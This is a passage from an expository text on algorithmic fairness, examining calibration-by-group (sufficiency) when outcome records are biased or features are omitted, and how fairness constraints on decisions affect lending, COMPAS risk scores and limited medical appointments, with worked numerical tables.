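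Missing people can have similar effects. Pfohl and colleagues examine how a model that is the best possible for each group in the data behaves in the population the data came from. If healthy people are half as likely as sick people to enter the records, whatever their group, a recorded rate of 0.50 corresponds to a true rate of 0.33 in every group. The score is too high but still sufficient. If healthy people are underrecorded in this way in only one group, a score of 0.50 means 0.33 in that group and 0.50 in the other, and this difference can't be detected from the recorded data alone.

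### A correction that needs group labels

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to train a model to be sufficient for the true outcomes. They add a penalty to the training loss that estimates how much information a person's group adds about the true outcome once the score is known. This quantity is zero when the score is sufficient, and they prove that it limits the sufficiency gap. The training works as follows:

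1. Fit one small model that predicts the true outcome from the score, and another that predicts it from the score and the group. Both allow for the known error rates in each group's records.
2. Estimate how much better the second model predicts than the first. This is the penalty.
3. Adjust the main model to reduce its prediction loss plus a multiple of the penalty, then repeat.

Training needs each person's group label and each group's error rates, but the finished model doesn't need group labels for new people.

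In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues corrupted one group's outcomes in four tabular datasets. The table gives the sufficiency gap for the true outcomes. The last column comes from a model trained on the true outcomes.

| Task | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Trained on correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income bracket, by race | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
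| Passing the bar exam, by race | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| Violent crime rate, by ethnicity | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

The penalty reduced the gap in all four tasks and improved AUROC slightly or greatly, but the improvement on the crime data is within the variation between runs. It removed most of the harm done by the corrupted outcomes on Adult, but little of it on the income data. When combined with a loss function designed to tolerate errors in the outcomes, the penalty raised the gap on the income data from 0.030 to 0.054.

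Combined with another such loss, it gave the smallest gap on the bar-exam data, 0.050, but the model's AUROC was 0.257, which means it ranked students much worse than guessing would have.

These results also depend on information that a real project may lack. Zhang and colleagues gave the method the true error rates and chose its settings using correct outcomes on held-out data. When they estimated the error rates instead, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but predictive performance improved less. They acknowledge that estimating these rates is impossible in general without further assumptions.

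Error rates and sufficiency both depend on the recorded outcomes, so bad outcome data are not a reason to prefer equal error rates to sufficiency. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests as the outcome. If the police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, that distorts ProPublica's error rates as well as Northpointe's figures.

### When the score leaves out useful information

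A score can be calibrated within each group and still treat one group badly because it ignores information that would help that group's members. Liu and colleagues prove that no matter which features a model leaves out, it is still calibrated by group if it predicts the outcome rate from the remaining features and group membership.

Suppose a lender knows applicants' neighbourhoods and incomes, but uses only the neighbourhood. There are 1,000 applicants in each group.

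| Neighbourhood and income | Group 1 | Group 2 | Repayment rate | Lender's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| South, higher income | 50 | 450 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| South, lower income | 50 | 450 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The score is calibrated by group. At 0.8, both groups repay 80% of the time, and at 0.6, both repay 60% of the time, since half of each group's southern applicants have higher incomes. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.7, it accepts 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. If it also used income, it would accept 95% of group 1 and 55% of group 2. By leaving out income, the lender denies loans to 450 people in group 2 who are more likely to repay than anyone it approves.

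Comparing the two groups' calibration curves would not reveal the problem, but two other checks would. An accuracy comparison would show that the lender's score wastes information, because the average squared loss is 0.200 without income and 0.155 with it. Multicalibration would also detect the problem if its collection of groups included southern applicants with higher incomes, whose average score is 0.3 too low. Both checks require income records.

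A group can suffer in the same way without anyone intending it. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions with a fixed number of places, such as specialist appointments. If a predictor has more information about one group, it can identify more high-risk people there, and that group may get almost all the places. Their examples of groups that could lose out are patients with less complete medical histories and new faculty members applying for grants with shorter records than their older colleagues.

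Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 300 who are ill, and there are 100 appointments. Group 1 has good records, which identify 100 people with a risk of 0.9 and leave the other 900 at 0.23. Group 2 has poor records that don't distinguish between people, so everyone scores 0.3. The score is calibrated by group, but if the people with the highest scores get the appointments, all 100 go to group 1. The table compares this with two other ways to share the appointments.

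| Rule | Appointments for group 1 | Appointments for group 2 | Ill people seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| See the same share of ill people in each group | 25 | 75 | 45 |
| Maximise the product of the numbers of ill people seen in each group | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Under the second rule, equal opportunity, most appointments go to the group about which less is known. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this happens for many natural distributions of scores, and that the loss of benefit can be unlimited. They prove that the loss is bounded under the third rule, a form of proportional fairness. Better records for group 2 would be a more direct remedy, because doctors could then find the ill people in that group.

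### When a score becomes a decision

A sufficient score does not guarantee sufficient decisions, as the earlier lender example showed. A yes-or-no decision is sufficient if approved people have the outcome at the same rate in every group, and rejected people do too. COMPAS came close to equal reoffending rates among defendants labelled high risk, but less close among those labelled low risk, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

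Restoring sufficiency sometimes requires treating people strangely. Suppose half of group 1 has a repayment chance of 0.8 and half has 0.2, while in group 2 the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 approves the better half of each group. Approved applicants repay 80% of the time in group 1 and 90% in group 2. Among rejected applicants, 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 2 would have repaid. The lender's decisions violate sufficiency because these rates differ between the groups.

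The lender can't reach 90% and 10% for group 1, because that group's scores don't separate people well enough. The best sufficient rule therefore makes group 2's decisions worse by rejecting a random one in eight applicants with a chance of 0.9 and approving a random one in eight with a chance of 0.1. Group 2's rates become 80% and 20%, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that this problem is general when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The most profitable decisions that satisfy sufficiency are unfair within every group but one, because they select some people with a lower chance of the outcome ahead of others with a higher chance.

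A weaker requirement is that only the selected people have equal rates of the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, across groups. The best rule is then a separate cutoff for each group, but the cutoff can be a maximum instead of a minimum. In one simulation, a bank gains 7 on a loan that is repaid and loses 3 on a default. The overall repayment rate is 0.60 in the smaller group and 0.39 in the larger group, which is ten times its size. The bank does best by equalising the repayment rate among borrowers at 0.56. Because this is below the smaller group's overall rate, the bank refuses the people in that group who are most likely to repay, those with a repayment chance above 0.84, and lends to everyone else in it.

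The requirement can also hurt the group it might be expected to help. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data and assumed that releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy detains everyone with a risk above 0.15. Requiring equal reoffending rates among detained people raises the cutoff to 0.27 for white defendants and lowers it to 0.05 for everyone else, so the court would detain nearly all non-white defendants.

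Benger and Ligett give an exact method for finding the most accurate sufficient rule when scores take a limited set of values. For each group, they work out every achievable pair of outcome rates among approved and rejected people. A sufficient rule gives every group the same pair, so the method searches the edge of the region of pairs that all groups can achieve. It needs group membership and a score calibrated by group.

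On the Federal Reserve's credit-score data, the most accurate unrestricted rule was right for 88.2% of people. Among approved applicants, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid, while 20% of rejected white applicants and 13% of rejected Black applicants would have repaid. Under the best sufficient rule, 91% of approved applicants in each group repaid and accuracy fell to 86.8%. The share of rejected applicants who would have repaid rose to 23% in both groups. On Californian census data, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%, and differences between men and women of less than half a percentage point remained on average.

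With more groups, there may be no pair of rates that all of them can achieve. Benger and Ligett suggest that future methods could then minimize the differences between groups.

A decision-maker could also reasonably leave the decisions unchanged. Pfohl and colleagues note that if the benefit of a decision depends simply on a person's risk and places are unlimited, predicting as accurately as possible for each group is consistent with giving each the greatest benefit. In the example with two groups of borrowers, the random rejections and approvals make the outcome rates equal, but nobody in group 1 gains from them. One in eight of the best applicants in group 2 loses a loan, and the same number of people who will probably default get one.
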